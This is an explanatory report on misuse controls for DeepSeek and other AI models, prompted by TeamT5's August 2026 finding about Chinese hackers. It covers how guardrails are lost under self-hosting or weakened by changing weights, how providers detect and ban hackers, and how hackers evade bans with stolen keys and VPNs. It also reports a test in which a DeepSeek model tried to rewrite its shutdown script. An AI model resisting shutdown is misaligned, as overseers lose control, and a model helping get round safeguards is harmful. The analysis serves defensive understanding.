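# Misuse controls on DeepSeek and other open models in the August 2026 study of Chinese hackers

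## What are misuse controls, and what makes an open-weight model different?

In August 2026 the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-linked hacking groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing work to AI. Its researchers could not always tell which model a group had used, but they said hackers in China generally favour DeepSeek's models. Charles Li, the firm's chief analyst, called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story.

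Misuse controls, commonly called "guardrails", are the measures that limit harmful use of an AI model. They include the refusals a model learns in training, filters on what users type and what the model answers, inspection of traffic for signs of abuse, identity checks and account bans. People who say "guardrails" usually mean the refusals. The distinction matters for DeepSeek because every copy of the model includes its trained refusals, while the other controls run only on a company's servers.

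A state-linked group is a hacking group that researchers tie, with varying confidence, to a government. TeamT5 describes some of the hackers it follows as affiliated with the Chinese government. NDTV reports only that the activity of another group, which bought tools from a small hacking-software company, overlaps with operations that others attribute to Mustang Panda. The US Justice Department considers Mustang Panda government-backed.

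An agent framework is software that lets a model run commands and carry out a task over many steps, instead of answering one question at a time. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who paired DeepSeek with a framework called Hermes Agent. Users can combine frameworks and models from different developers. For instance, DeepSeek advertises its models as working with Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. So the name of a framework on a hacker's machine is not enough to identify the model the hacker used.

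### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights or parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well, then adjust them further until it answers the way its makers want. To run the model, a fairly short program loads the weights, takes in the user's prompt and computes the reply one fragment of text at a time. Anyone who has the weights and a strong enough computer can therefore run the model without an account with its maker or an internet connection.

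A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service its provider authorises. With OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, for example, the user sends a prompt over the internet, the provider's computers run the model, and only the answer comes back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) notes that developers can download and customise such models. It also describes them as making the technology's inner workings public, which is a slight overstatement, since nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up its weights.

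The press often calls these models "open-source", and so does DeepSeek. The term comes from software, where source code is the human-readable text used to build a program, and "open-source" means that anyone may read that text, change it and rebuild the program. For a model, the nearest equivalent to source code would be the training data and training code, while the weights are more like the finished program.

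In a 12-page risk policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek promises to describe the training data with each release, but not to release the data. The Chinese technology reporter 程 (2026) goes through the policy point by point in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The policy's status is unclear. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, and later accounts rely on copies that readers had saved. The policy is still the fullest description of how DeepSeek divides up its safeguards.

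"Open-weight" is thus the more accurate term, and specialists such as Brand and Lambert (2026) use it in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. The missing training data hardly matter for misuse, though, because a hacker who wants to run or alter DeepSeek needs the weights, which are public.

### DeepSeek's models and licence at the end of 2026

DeepSeek is an AI developer based in Hangzhou. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, it describes itself as a research team that explores artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) and keeps to an open-source approach. In practice, it both sells access to its models and gives the weights away.

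*DeepSeek V4 Preview Release* (DeepSeek, 2026) introduced the two models in DeepSeek's current generation, V4, on 24 April. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for any one fragment of text. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Using only some of the weights at a time greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the computer still has to store all of them. At one byte per weight, V4-Pro takes up about 1.6 terabytes, which is far more than a laptop's memory can hold but fits on a group of specialised servers. V4-Flash needs less than a fifth of that.

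DeepSeek then released the finished version of V4-Pro on 13 August. V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion weights and can read images, came out on 10 September, and DeepSeek released a revision on 17 October. By November, when other people's software sent prompts to "deepseek-flash" through the company's programming interface (API), V4.1-Flash answered them.

The hacking that TeamT5 described in August cannot have involved V4.1-Flash, which did not exist yet, so the groups must have used earlier releases. DeepSeek can retire a model on its API whenever it likes. For example, it gave users until 24 July 2026 to stop using two older model names, after which requests to those names would fail. But it has no comparable way to retire a copy that someone has already downloaded.

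Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that the weights of V4.1-Flash are on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, under the MIT License. DeepSeek releases most of its downloadable weights on the same terms, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The MIT License, a short software licence, lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material for any purpose, provided the copyright notice stays attached.

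That seems inconsistent with the December policy. According to 程, DeepSeek counts licence agreements and acceptable-use terms among its safeguards for open-weight releases, and says they cover all the harms in the policy, including cyberattacks. The company may mean separate terms, or a different licence for later models. The distinction seems unlikely to make much difference here, because licence terms will not deter a group that breaks into foreign companies for a government.

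### Three ways to use DeepSeek

"The hackers used DeepSeek" can describe three quite different arrangements, and what separates them is who can see the prompts.

The simplest case is DeepSeek's own hosted service, which people use through its chat website, app or API. The model runs on the company's servers, so DeepSeek can inspect every prompt and answer. It also collects information about its users. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's privacy policy, under which DeepSeek estimates a user's location from their internet address, partly to spot unusual logins, and keeps order and transaction data from paying customers. A careful hacker can falsify some of this information, but investigators can still use it.

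The licence allows commercial use, so other companies can also download the weights, run the model on their own servers and sell access. Prompts then go to the host, which decides whether to monitor them, and DeepSeek does not see them unless the host passes them on. Other apps forward each prompt to DeepSeek's API, where both the app's developer and DeepSeek can read it. Users often cannot tell which kind of app they are using, and neither can an outside researcher who sees only the app's output.

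The third way is self-hosting, where users run the downloaded weights on hardware they own or rent. Normally, nobody else sees the prompts. A cloud company that rents out the machines knows who pays and how much computing the customer uses, but it does not ordinarily inspect what the customer's programs are doing. According to 程's summary of its policy, DeepSeek counts local control of data as one of the benefits of open weights. A hospital that runs the model itself does not have to send patient records to DeepSeek in Hangzhou, but self-hosting also keeps a hacker's prompts private.

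Hackers have little financial reason to host the model themselves. In September, DeepSeek priced V4.1-Flash at $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of new input and $0.60 per million of output during off-peak hours, and double those rates at peak hours. Input that its servers still hold from an earlier request costs $0.003 per million. Franzen points out that an agent working through a long task rereads the same material many times, so much of its input is billed at that lowest rate. A hacker who self-hosts is therefore probably after secrecy, or the freedom to alter the model, more than savings.

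### The controls a request meets

A hosted service with a full set of misuse controls applies them to a request in the order below. The last column shows what remains of each control when a user downloads the weights and self-hosts the model.

| Control | What it does | Where it sits | Under self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and identity checks | Decide who gets an account | Server | Absent |
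| Input filter | Screens the prompt before the model answers | Server | Absent |
| Trained refusal | Makes the model decline a harmful request | Weights | Present, until someone alters the weights |
| Output filter | Screens the answer before the user receives it | Server | Absent |
| Log review | Looks for patterns of abuse in stored traffic | Server | Absent |
| Account ban | Ends the user's access | Server | Absent |

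Sign-up checks range from an email address to proof of identity, and some providers exclude whole categories of customer. Anthropic, for example, blocks companies under Chinese control from its services, as NDTV notes. Bans depend on these checks, because a ban has little effect on someone who can open another account under a new name.

The two filters are separate programs, often small AI models themselves, that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. On 13 November, *The full DeepSeek App experience, now via API* (DeepSeek, 2026) announced a filter of this kind for API customers, called "safety checks". It screens both inputs and outputs and returns a refusal signal when it detects a risk. DeepSeek requires developers of public-facing apps to switch it on. The wording suggests that developers of private tools, which would include a hacker's attack software, don't have to.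 DeepSeek may well run other checks on API traffic that the announcement doesn't mention.

Unlike everything else in the table, trained refusal is part of the model's own behaviour, not a separate program. The company produces it in the same way as the model's other behaviour, by adjusting the weights. According to 程, DeepSeek's staff vet the sources of the training text and filter it, then train the model further on labelled examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers the company wants. Because the refusals are in the weights, anyone who downloads the model gets them too, but can also change them by changing the weights.

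A log review can catch what the filters miss. Many steps of an attack look harmless individually because network administrators routinely ask models about server addresses and software faults. Several hundred such requests from one account, all about one company's systems, look more suspicious, but a provider has to keep and review records to notice the pattern. Providers call this review and the filtering together "abuse monitoring", and it requires the traffic to pass through their own servers.

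An evaluation of V4-Pro gives one rough measure of how much server-side controls add in DeepSeek's case. DeepSeek commissioned it from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, and the results came out on 25 November. In one test, ChinaTechNews reports, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without provider-side guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The test concerned a model escaping human control rather than a person misusing it, so these figures are not refusal rates for hackers' requests. They do suggest that the same model can behave quite differently in DeepSeek's service and on a private server.

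DeepSeek does not dispute this. Its December policy states that the safety guardrails on its servers do not come with the weights, and that its control over how people use a model weakens once the weights are out, 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The policy therefore treats offering a model on DeepSeek's servers and releasing its weights as separate decisions. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that before DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it has to test the model with the service-level safeguards off, which is how downstream users could run it.

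DeepSeek plans to monitor downloaded models by following press reports and research about them and by taking messages through a contact address. This way, it would learn of a hacker who runs the model themselves only after someone else, most likely the victim or a firm like TeamT5, had found the attack and chosen to disclose it.

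## What did the August 2026 study find, and how strong is its evidence?

TeamT5's findings became public through a Bloomberg news story, *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), which India's Deccan Chronicle carried on 25 August. NDTV published the same text under its own headline. The story reports that the groups used AI to develop advanced malicious software as well as for routine tasks.

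The researchers also told Bloomberg that in recent months they had obtained scripts and logs showing government-affiliated hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations, alongside a mix of other open models. Scripts are short programs that automate a task, and logs are records that software keeps as it runs. Both can be good evidence of which model a hacker used, because a program that sends prompts to a model usually has to include the model's name. Finished malware seldom contains that name, so an analyst who recovers only the malware has to guess from the style of the code. That may be why TeamT5 could not always identify the model.

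Bloomberg does not report that its journalists saw TeamT5's scripts and logs, so the firm is the only source for their existence and content. Bloomberg does report that the journalists reviewed the screenshots for a separate discovery in the same story, by the security firm CyCraft.

DeepSeek, the Chinese embassy in Washington and China's foreign ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Anthropic, whose Claude Code appears in one of the cases, did not answer questions. An OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company is committed to identifying and stopping abuse of its models. DeepSeek could check the claims against its own records if any of the hackers used its hosted service, but it has given no sign of having done so.

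### The three DeepSeek cases

The strongest part of the study covers three named groups, although TeamT5 was not equally sure which model each group used.

A group known as Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to create exploit code, which takes advantage of flaws in other software. In this case, Bloomberg identifies the model as DeepSeek without qualifying it with "probably". It does not say whether the code worked or whom Grimfengxi used it against.

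Huapi used a Chinese AI model to attack the email system of a Taiwanese company. The researchers said the model was "likely" DeepSeek. It is unclear how much the AI contributed to the attack.

The third group, Teleboyi, used "the platform" to collect 1,000 IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the internet) and map a company's domains. Hackers do this kind of reconnaissance to work out what a target owns before they try to break in. Bloomberg presumably means DeepSeek by "the platform", but the phrase directly follows a sentence about Huapi, which probably, but not certainly, used DeepSeek.

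These cases show that hackers found DeepSeek useful, but they say much less about its guardrails. Collecting addresses and mapping domains is routine work for network administrators, and ordinary software did it long before language models, so a model with strict controls might well have helped Teleboyi too. The exploit code is stronger evidence of weak guardrails, though professional security testers also ask for such code, and some providers allow it in some circumstances. Bloomberg does not report how DeepSeek responded to any particular request in the three cases, or whether it refused any of them first.

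In June 2026 researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found evidence of similar activity on 13 servers in Hong Kong, which held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' own logs. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the attackers used Claude Code with DeepSeek-v4-pro. They targeted government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, as well as financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia. SC Media gives the exact model version, which Bloomberg does not do for any of TeamT5's cases. It calls the attackers "Chinese actors" but does not tie them to the Chinese government.

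Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) covers the first half of the year and lists AI-enhanced exploit development by a group the firm calls Earth Krahan. On 31 July, Poireault (2026) also reported a lone Chinese-speaking hacker's use of DeepSeek in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*.

Security firms each invent their own names for hacking groups, so some of these cases may overlap with TeamT5's. Still, because several firms worked from different material, there is little reason to doubt that hackers in China use DeepSeek, but the doubling has no comparable support.

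### Did TeamT5 publish the figures itself?

Bloomberg does not cite a report by title or give a sample size or counting method. Other outlets wrote as if a report existed. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) refers to "new research" from TeamT5, but credits the findings to "Yahoo and other outlets". Perez Izquierdo's *DeepSeek y los hackers de Xi Jinping* (2026), written for the Argentine outlet Infobae, mentions an original report by TeamT5 but also credits Bloomberg with the news.

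One candidate is TeamT5's review of hacking in the Asia-Pacific region in 2025, apparently titled *Industrialization of Intrusions*. The Taiwanese blogger megakotaro (2026) linked to it on 3 September in *《企業端點完美防禦》34-來自台灣，征服世界*. The blogger concluded from it that China builds up hacking ability as a national effort, and added that some seemingly ordinary security firms carry out attacks under government contract. The blogger does not mention DeepSeek or a doubling in the post.

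Bloomberg does not cite the review for the doubling or for the claim about controls, and it is unconfirmed whether the review contains either. A review of 2025 could include an early version of the count, but it is very unlikely to cover scripts and logs that TeamT5 obtained in the months before August 2026.

TeamT5 sells protection against the groups it counts, including software for finding intruders on a company's computers, so it benefits when customers think the danger is growing. It also sees attacks that few others see. The company says it draws on Taiwan's location, its language skills and more than two decades of research, and that it serves governments, banks and technology companies. Neither its commercial interest nor its access settles whether the doubling is right, but a published method would let other researchers check it.

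### How the wording changed

Li used the phrase "very low cyber guardrails". Elsewhere in the story, Bloomberg describes DeepSeek's cybersecurity barriers as "relatively lax". CybersecAsia similarly wrote of "limited safeguards" and "limited safety restrictions".

Perez Izquierdo's Infobae article went further, describing DeepSeek's security controls as "prácticamente inexistentes" (practically nonexistent) and, in the headline, "casi nulos" (almost nil). The same article quotes Li in Spanish as describing "muy pocas" (very few) barriers. "Practically nonexistent" is Infobae's phrase, so attributing it to TeamT5 overstates what the firm said.

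Bloomberg also does not report that TeamT5 measured the controls, which would involve giving several models the same set of harmful requests and counting the refusals. Li's comparison with Western models, whose guardrails "require a lot more effort to bypass", seems to be an experienced analyst's judgement from watching hackers at work. That is some evidence, particularly as hackers' habits reveal which model gives them less trouble. But we cannot tell from it how often DeepSeek refuses, or whether Li was thinking of its trained refusals, the monitoring on its servers or both.

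Perez Izquierdo writes in Infobae that Claude and OpenAI's Codex refused similar offensive tasks under the same parameters while DeepSeek carried them out. Readers could easily think that TeamT5 had tested this, but the claim appears to come from the July investigation by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, which concerned one hacker. CybersecAsia also mixes up the two investigations, listing Unit 42's hacker among the groups that TeamT5's research identified.

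The claim about the doubling also changed. In Bloomberg's version, attacks more than doubled *since* the groups began to use AI. CybersecAsia changed "AI" to "DeepSeek and other open-source AI models", and Infobae changed it to DeepSeek alone. In OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, hackers doubled their attacks *by* integrating DeepSeek. The entry also extends the claim from state-affiliated hackers to independent ones. It is labeled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

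TeamT5 could not always identify the model behind an attack, so it had no basis for attributing the whole rise in attacks to DeepSeek, and Bloomberg does not report that TeamT5 tried to. But Bloomberg's opening sentence encourages that conclusion by saying that Chinese hackers are "ramping up attacks after integrating DeepSeek" and other open models.

### What does "more than doubled" count?

Bloomberg does not define an attack. The word can refer to a single malicious email, a scan of a company's network, a successful break-in, or a months-long campaign that reaches fifty companies. A group that uses AI to automate its scanning might run ten times as many scans and still break into no more companies than before. A doubling of attacks would therefore be a modest result if the unit is a scan, but alarming if it is a successful break-in.

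The starting point is just as uncertain. "Since they began" using AI suggests a different date for each group, as hackers presumably did not all adopt AI in the same month. TeamT5 would have needed to know each date, which is difficult if the evidence often does not identify the model. The finding would also be circular if analysts took a sudden jump in a group's output as a sign that it had started using AI, because output would then always appear to rise after adoption. Nothing in the coverage suggests that TeamT5 made this mistake, but a reader cannot rule it out without the method.

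Knowing how long the doubling took would also help. A doubling within six months would be a sharp change, but one over three years is growth of about 26% a year, which an expanding hacking programme might achieve without AI.

Then there is the gap between the attacks that happen and the attacks that a security firm finds. Specialists call this kind of activity an advanced persistent threat, or APT. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025) defines it as a covert, long-term attack, typically by state-sponsored hackers, that often goes undetected for long periods. TeamT5 can only count what it detects, so its count is roughly

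attacks found = attacks carried out × share detected.

A firm can detect a larger share because it wins more customers, improves its software, or happens to find a server that a careless hacker left open. The table below uses **invented numbers**, not TeamT5's, to show how this changes a count.

| Invented scenario | Before | After | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only detection improves | 400 attacks, 20% detected: 80 found | 400 attacks, 45% detected: 180 found | 2.25 times |
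| Only attacks increase | 400 attacks, 20% detected: 80 found | 900 attacks, 20% detected: 180 found | 2.25 times |
| Both increase | 400 attacks, 20% detected: 80 found | 500 attacks, 34% detected: 170 found | About 2.1 times |
| Attacks increase but become stealthier | 400 attacks, 20% detected: 80 found | 1,000 attacks, 10% detected: 100 found | 1.25 times |

In the top row, the count rises from 80 to 180 although the hackers are no busier than before. The row below has the same counts, but there the hackers have more than doubled their attacks. Someone who saw only the counts could not tell whether attacks had increased.

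TeamT5's count may instead understate the rise (bottom row) if, as Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models*, AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect.

### What else could have increased the attacks?

If the number of attacks did double, AI would be one possible cause, but several others were also present during the same period.

The groups may simply have had more people and better suppliers. Bloomberg's story describes a startup of about ten employees that developed hacking tools and sold them to at least four hacking groups, each of which ran its own campaigns. It charged between 300,000 and 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its software. Groups that can buy tools instead of building them can carry out more attacks. But the startup used ChatGPT in at least one attack, so AI and outsourcing are not fully separate explanations.

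The government may also have given hackers more work. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026), which covers April to September 2026, describes campaigns in Southeast Asia and Oceania that appear to support Chinese police efforts against organised crime, including online fraud. It also describes a broad cluster of activity against Taiwan's semiconductor industry. A Taiwanese firm would notice an increase in that activity right away, whatever tools the hackers used.

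Hackers also have more openings in a year when more serious software flaws are published, even if their skills and numbers stay the same. When a developer announces a flaw and releases a fix, hackers learn of the flaw, and customers who are slow to install the fix remain exposed. AI can add to this effect by helping people find flaws and turn published ones into working attacks faster. To separate the effects of AI and new flaws, TeamT5 would need to compare groups that adopted AI with similar groups that did not, over the same months. Bloomberg does not mention such a comparison.

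Finally, a claim about state-affiliated groups depends on identifying who carried out each attack, and this has become harder. *Cyber menu 2025*, from Estonia's state cybersecurity agency, RIA, notes that Chinese groups share tools, which often makes it difficult to link a tool to one group. If analysts start to assign more of the unclear cases to state-affiliated groups, the total for those groups rises without any new attacks.

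In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) expects AI to make attribution even harder. Uren's example is a report by the security firm Bitdefender on a group it calls SilkParasite, which spies on governments in Central Asia. Bitdefender has medium confidence that the group is linked to China. SilkParasite had built seven families of remote-access software, five of them previously undocumented, and the code contained signs of AI assistance. Two of the programs had the same overall design but were written in different programming languages. Bitdefender suspects that the group wrote one specification and had AI help it build the program twice, but says the resemblance is not conclusive.

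This case makes TeamT5's explanation more plausible, since a disciplined group apparently used AI to do more of what it already did. It also shows how a count could go wrong, because an analyst who found these programs separately might attribute them to several groups or fail to link some of them to any group.

### How other counts compare

Other organisations' figures do not show a sudden doubling across the board, but they count different things.

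The cybersecurity firm S2W counts attacks by state-sponsored groups from North Korea, China and Russia. *State-sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5%* (Park, 2026) reports that these attacks rose 7.5% in the first half of 2026, from 147 in the previous six months, which implies a new total of about 158. If Chinese attacks had doubled between the two half-years while the other countries' held steady, China would have accounted for only about 11 of the original 147, which seems far too few. But the groups TeamT5 follows may have doubled their attacks over a longer period, or mainly against targets in Taiwan that S2W does not see.

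ESET reports that activity by groups aligned with Middle Eastern countries increased from the previous half-year. Its summary of China-aligned groups describes whom they targeted but mentions no overall increase. This is weak evidence, because ESET says the published cases are only a subset of those it gives paying customers.

Singapore's figures suggest that the doubling TeamT5 reported proves little about DeepSeek. DW (2025) quotes the Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam as saying that suspected APT attacks on the country more than quadrupled from 2021 to 2024. According to RIA, DeepSeek became known to the wider public at the start of 2025, so this larger rise came before most people had heard of it. The comparison is imperfect because Singapore's figure covers suspected attacks from any country, and hackers may have used other AI models by 2024.

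It seems likely that TeamT5 saw a large increase in attacks by the groups it tracks, and that AI contributed to it. The published evidence does not show how much AI contributed, and DeepSeek's share is even less certain.

### Why do hackers choose DeepSeek?

In the quotation, Li gives two reasons, that DeepSeek is relatively powerful and that its guardrails are low. The researchers told Bloomberg that its low running cost and the ability to customise it were also reasons. Their comments on other models suggest that cost matters at least as much as the guardrails that headlines focused on.

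The most useful comparison is with Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, which the researchers consider more powerful than DeepSeek's models. TeamT5 had not recorded an incident involving Kimi K3, which suggests that hackers are not simply choosing the strongest Chinese model. TeamT5 believes Kimi K3 is prohibitively expensive for them to run. Bloomberg does not specify whether this refers to Moonshot's prices or the cost of hardware, but either would add up quickly for a hacker who leaves an agent working for hours.

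However, Kimi K3 may have been used in some of the attacks for which TeamT5 could not identify the model. Its absence from the recorded incidents suggests that hackers rarely use it, but doesn't prove that they never do.

| Model | Capability | Cost | Controls | Use in the cases Bloomberg reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "Relatively powerful" | Low | "Very low" guardrails | Grimfengxi, Teleboyi, probably Huapi |
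| Kimi K3 | Higher than DeepSeek's | Too high for hackers, in TeamT5's view | Not reported | None recorded |
| Western closed models | "Highly sought-after" | Not reported | "Much more strict" | Some, including Slime22's use of Claude |

The table has too many gaps to show which reason matters most. Bloomberg does not report how strict Kimi K3's controls are. If they are as weak as DeepSeek's, price alone could be keeping hackers away, but if they are stricter, they may also play a part. TeamT5 attributes the absence of Kimi K3 cases to the model's price, so the firm evidently does not think that hackers choose a model by its guardrails alone.

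Customisation is hard to separate from weak controls. Companies have ordinary reasons to train a model further on their own material or fit it to their software, but customising an open-weight model can also mean weakening its trained refusals. A hacker who values DeepSeek because it is customisable may therefore mean that its guardrails can be weakened. Bloomberg does not report that any of the three groups altered the model, so the standard version may already have answered enough of their requests.

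Access probably plays a part too, although the researchers did not list it. A hacker in China can get DeepSeek's models easily, while Anthropic blocks companies under Chinese control. TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats* examines such conditions country by country to explain why state-aligned hackers in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran adopt AI in the ways they do.

The best evidence that controls influence hackers' choices is Li's remark about the extra effort that Western models require. For a group with a deadline and a cheap alternative, that effort could determine which model it uses. If so, stricter controls on DeepSeek might push some hackers towards another inexpensive open model, especially as they already use a mix of them. Some will still put in the effort with Western models, as Slime22 did with Claude and the hacking-tool startup did with ChatGPT.

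## How do closed-model providers catch hackers, and how often do they fail?

Slime22 and the hacking-tool startup both got useful help from closed American models. The providers of those models could in principle read any request, but they handle far too much traffic for people to read it all, so they use software to pick out a small part for investigators to interpret.

### From a suspicious request to a ban

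Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the company's process in six stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI and Google don't describe theirs as neatly, but the cases they publish follow much the same steps.

Detection relies heavily on classifiers, programs that score prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Providers cannot base bans on classifiers alone, because hackers are so rare among their users. As an invented example, suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them help an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 900 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in twelve would be right, so a provider that banned every flagged user would mostly ban network administrators, students and professional security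 testers.

Some leads come from elsewhere. Anthropic also gets them from its enforcement staff, from intelligence partners such as security firms, and from public information.

The provider then looks for the rest of the operation, since hacking groups rarely keep to one account. Investigators can compare the accounts' languages, connections, targets and habits. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The users were producing comments and cartoons about US policy, but the same clues help identify hackers' accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a harder case. Several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, each used their own tools,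 but investigators linked them through their similar methods and aims.

People then read the flagged activity to work out what the users were trying to do and whether it worked. They also check it against evidence outside the provider's records. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators searched public sources and found online activity consistent with tactics that a ChatGPT user had described.

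This stage can reveal much about the hackers. Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking group and concluded that its members probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic does not explain how it learned this, but people who use an AI model all day tend to tell it a lot about themselves.

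A provider can ban hackers without knowing who they are, because breaking the terms of use is reason enough. Anthropic attributes activity only where the evidence allows. It then bans the accounts and uses what it learns to improve its classifiers. After banning the Changsha group, for example, it added monitoring to catch related activity. Google also disables malicious accounts on its Gemini models, according to *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a May 2026 report from its threat intelligence group.

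The last stage is to warn people, because a ban doesn't help a company whose data the hackers already have. In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic contacted victims, government authorities and other companies. Providers also share indicators of compromise, traces such as the internet addresses a group used. Any company can search its records for these and may discover a break-in it had missed. Anthropic's September report includes indicators for several of its cases.

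Google has an extra source of leads because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims. Google's May report describes a criminal group that planned to attack many organisations through a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that the group had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe the model was Gemini, so Google had no account to disable. It told the software's developer about the flaw instead, and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

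### How many hackers do they catch?

Anthropic has published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned more accounts than that, but included only cases with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques.

OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of over 40 networks disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. The total includes scams and political influence campaigns as well as hacking. One network can contain many accounts, so readers can't tell from the two companies' figures which one catches more hackers.

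Neither figure tells us how often monitoring fails, since published cases show only the misuse that somebody caught. To work out the share caught, we would also need the number missed:

share caught = accounts caught ÷ (accounts caught + accounts missed).

If Anthropic's 832 accounts were 90% of all the malicious ones, it missed about 92, and if they were 10%, it missed nearly 7,500. The published count is consistent with either. A rising number of bans would be as ambiguous as TeamT5's rising count of attacks.

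Security firms regularly find evidence of AI use on victims' computers or hackers' servers without help from the AI provider. If Anthropic disclosed what share of those users it had already banned, that would give a rough estimate of the share of hackers it catches. The estimate would be imperfect, since careless hackers are probably easier for everyone to find, but it would be much more informative than the number of bans.

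Providers also can't see the whole operation when hackers divide their work between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse for OpenAI, said this leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of how hackers use any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). A provider might see a request for help with an ordinary-looking program but not the attack it was for.

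### Blocking countries and vetting professionals

Providers also try to keep some users out entirely. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused any company that is more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever it is based. The rule therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

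A rule like this works best on companies that want to obey the law and have a reputation to protect, and it does much less to stop hackers who lie about who and where they are. The users in OpenAI's June case reached ChatGPT through VPNs, and the Changsha group used Claude for a sustained campaign despite Anthropic's restrictions.

Hackers can also use somebody else's account. Anthropic describes a criminal trade in API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model. Thieves steal the keys from legitimate customers, and resellers use them to sell cheap access. The buyer never has to pass Anthropic's sign-up checks, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. This also makes monitoring harder, because the hacker's requests are mixed in with the customer's own. Anthropic emphasises that the thieves did not break into its own systems.

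Resellers may not deliver the model they advertise. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' prompts to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. A hacker who buys access through a reseller may therefore be wrong about which model they are using, and a researcher who relies on the hacker's notes may repeat the mistake.

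A professional tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit code, and the model cannot verify who is asking. Strict refusals therefore hamper legitimate testing, but relaxing them for everyone would help criminals. Providers can address this with vetted-access programmes, in which they check people's identity and work in advance and give wider access to those who pass.

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets users who verify their identity get help with security work that the company otherwise restricts. Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In April, it offered the model only to a group of companies and other organisations that look after important software, through Project Glasswing.

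There is some evidence that tighter controls on the strongest models help. Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which it says have additional safeguards. This could partly be because fewer hackers tried those models, or because Anthropic missed some misuse.

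Vetted access also gives hackers a reason to target the people who have it. Anthropic reports attempts to get into restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group stole customers' API keys but never gained access to the model.

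### The Claude Code campaign of September 2025

In the best-known case of a provider catching state-linked hackers, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, in mid-September 2025. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic published its account that November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

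The group tried to break into about 30 organisations. NDTV reports that the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says that only a small number of the attempts succeeded, and does not name the victims.

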